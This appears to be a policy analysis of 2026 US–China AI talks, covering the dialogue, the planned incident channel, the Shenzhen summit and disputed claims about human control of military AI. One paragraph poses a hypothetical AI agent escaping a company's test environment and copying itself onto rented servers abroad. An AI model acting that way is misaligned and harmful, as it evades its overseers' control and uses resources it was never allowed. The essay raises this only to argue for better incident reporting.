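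Trump and Xi approached the subject very differently in public. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this "is China's position also". Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press report, also quotes him as writing that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department. Later that day, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Xi's remark differs from the position Trump had attributed to China, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets it as some openness to setting boundaries.

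The governments' written statements were more cooperative than Trump's post. The White House published its version late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical, so officials had evidently negotiated the wording. In each, the governments create a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

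The American and Chinese accounts differ in two small ways. The Americans called the subject "Super Intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House also promised the next exchange *by* November, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) puts the next round *in* November.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told the network that there had been no major breakthrough but the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

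In the following days, Chinese officials wanted to be seen as supporting the dialogue. One called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), and a spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The dialogue has had at least one round, in September, and it is unclear whether there has been another. Before the Shenzhen summit Bessent said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count that meeting as the November exchange. But five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still had a caption that listed the next round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate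 session by early December or published a list of the participating experts.

There is even less sign of a working channel. In September, Ben Berkowitz of Axios pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

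The channel's usefulness depends on these details. Suppose that an AI agent gets out of a Chinese company's test environment and starts copying itself onto rented servers in Virginia. The company has to notice the escape and report it to a Chinese ministry, which would be very embarrassing. Someone in the ministry has to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report to the Americans, then reach an American official who is available and understands what an AI agent is. The message has to include enough about the agent for American server operators to recognise it, but the company will want to keep its methods secret. The Americans also have to believe that the escape was an accident. If the two governments have not settled these steps in advance, officials will have to work them out while the agent spreads.

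In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the November round of talks should settle. Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side told the account that China and the United States had left the specifics for November because time was very short in September. The first task was to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The next was to decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to.

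A rule with deadlines and consequences would go well beyond anything the two governments have announced. The account does not speak for the negotiators, but state-linked media rarely suggest ideas the leadership would find unacceptable. According to the article, without reports there will also be no collection of past cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. That is a good reason to report near misses as well as disasters.

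Beijing has not always been willing to talk during a crisis. China and the United States have had a direct line between their defence ministries since 2008, but when the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. American officials value such lines for calming crises, whereas Beijing has tended to treat a call as a favour to withhold from a government that has just offended it. An AI channel could avoid this problem if engineers ran it and used it routinely for small incidents, because refusing to answer would then break an established habit.

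### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described ambitious plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Sheehan recommends a similar exchange of testing methods.

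Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that China was hosting. Trump then told NBC that both leaders thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails", although eight weeks earlier he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He said they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reports the interview, also quotes him as saying the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The phrase therefore had no agreed content, and the most one can infer is that Trump no longer objected to the word "guardrails".

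Bessent made a more specific claim a day later. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the interview, in which he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

If Xi did agree to that, his promise is much broader than the one of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in more than one way. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing its target. A moment later he spoke of "major military actions", and then said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". Under that last version, a general could order an attack and leave every later decision to machines. Bessent also didn't say what "involved" means. A person might approve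 each strike, or might watch a screen and be able to intervene only in theory.

In China's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and to keep it "always" under human control. The article does not mention military decisions, guardrails or the new dialogue.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
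| Dialogue, September | Agreed, on "Super Intelligence" | Agreed, on "AI" |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military decisions, November | Humans must be involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Guardrails, November | "At least minimum", undefined, according to Trump | Not mentioned |
| Human control, November | Bessent applies it to military decisions | Xi applies it to AI in general |

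Xinhua's report is short and may have left the point out. Or Xi may have repeated his usual sentence about human control, and Bessent interpreted it, perhaps deliberately, as a military commitment. By contrast, both governments put the nuclear promise in writing in Lima in 2024. Until Beijing confirms the broader promise in some form, it is best to regard it as an American description of a conversation.

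China's earlier conduct on military AI gives some reason for caution. In 2018 it told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify, and it did not support a ban on developing them. In September 2024 it declined to join about 60 countries, including the United States, in endorsing principles for military AI at a summit in Seoul.

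### Three days after the chip rule

Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after Washington published its rule on rented compute, and there he asked for more coordination on AI safety.

This matters because Beijing has often cut off talks to punish Washington. In August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan, it suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military ones. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan, only eight months after they began. In November 2026 Beijing had an obvious opportunity to cut off talks again, and a grievance about AI itself.

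Still, the meeting is weaker evidence than it looks. Xi was hosting the summit and could hardly have turned away his most important guest. He also had other interests to protect, including a trade truce due to expire in January and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Chips may also anger Beijing less than Taiwan does, and a government already trying to replace American chips had less reason to wreck a summit over them. Bessent himself remarked on the "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200.

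A better test would be whether Chinese officials attend the next working session on AI, where no trade truce is at stake. If the November round was delayed because of the chip rule, that would be a bad sign for the idea of keeping safety talks separate from chip disputes. A delay because nobody had time to organise it would be disappointing but much less important. The public record does not settle which, if either, happened.

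### How much should anyone expect of this?

After three years, China and the United States still have no binding agreement on AI and no way to check whether either keeps its promises. The only commitment both have confirmed in substance, on nuclear weapons, rules out something neither was planning to do. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

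Beijing also gains from looking responsible. It is promoting its own international AI organisation in Shanghai, and it wants poorer countries to see China as the power that shares technology and takes safety seriously. Xi gives up nothing by calling for human control when Trump rejects regulation at the same event, as he did in Shenzhen. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions there. Gromyko's 1946 plan to ban atomic weapons served Moscow in a similar way.

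The comparison with Gromyko is limited, because his plan would have required the Americans to disarm first, whereas the incident channel requires the same of both sides and Washington has accepted it. Beijing also agreed to the channel's terms in writing, although it could have stopped at speeches if it only wanted to look good.

The case for hope rests mostly on how the talks have progressed. In 2023 the two governments agreed only to talk. By September 2026 they had a named dialogue, a planned incident channel and matching texts, even though the American president had been much less interested in the subject than his predecessor. China was building as fast as it could throughout, and export controls on it were tighter at the end of this period than at the beginning. Commentators are already discussing harder questions. Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers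 must do before they release a system, the area where China's own binding rules are weakest.

The sceptics are right that nothing the two governments have agreed would yet stop an accident or slow one down. But blaming this on Chinese unwillingness goes too far, because Washington has hardly tested whether Beijing is willing. The president says he opposes strong rules, his Treasury secretary wants to exchange testing methods, and neither has publicly proposed an obligation for Beijing to accept or refuse. On a few matters, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, the Chinese side has made the more detailed public proposals.

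Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the people who will run the channel, have them exchange a test message every month and publish a short list of incidents that each side will report. If Beijing refused steps this small, its refusal would be much more informative than anything it has said so far.
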